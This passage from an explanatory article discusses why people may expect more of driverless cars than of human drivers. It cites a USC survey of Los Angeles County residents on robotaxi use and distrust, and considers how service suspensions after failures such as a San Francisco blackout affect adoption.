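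But people can have good reasons to expect more of a machine. Passengers cannot correct its mistakes, one fault can affect a whole fleet, and other road users never agreed to share the road with it. Slotkin writes that nobody was injured in the blackout, but stalled cars delayed an ambulance.

It is also unclear how much fear slows adoption, because most Americans live where no robotaxi operates. Los Angeles County offers a partial test, since Waymo has been open to the public in part of the county since 2024. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed by the University of Southern California between February and May 2026 had used a driverless ride service. The national share is the same, and most county residents doubted that the cars were safe. Availability is therefore probably not the only obstacle, though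 price, waiting times and the limited service area could matter as much as fear.

Rare failures can also slow adoption even if users' opinions don't change. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Waymo temporarily took its cars off freeways, so people who still wanted those rides could not get them. To measure the effect on users separately, Waymo could compare passengers whose cars stalled during the blackout with passengers who rode elsewhere in San Francisco that evening, and count how many in each group booked again.
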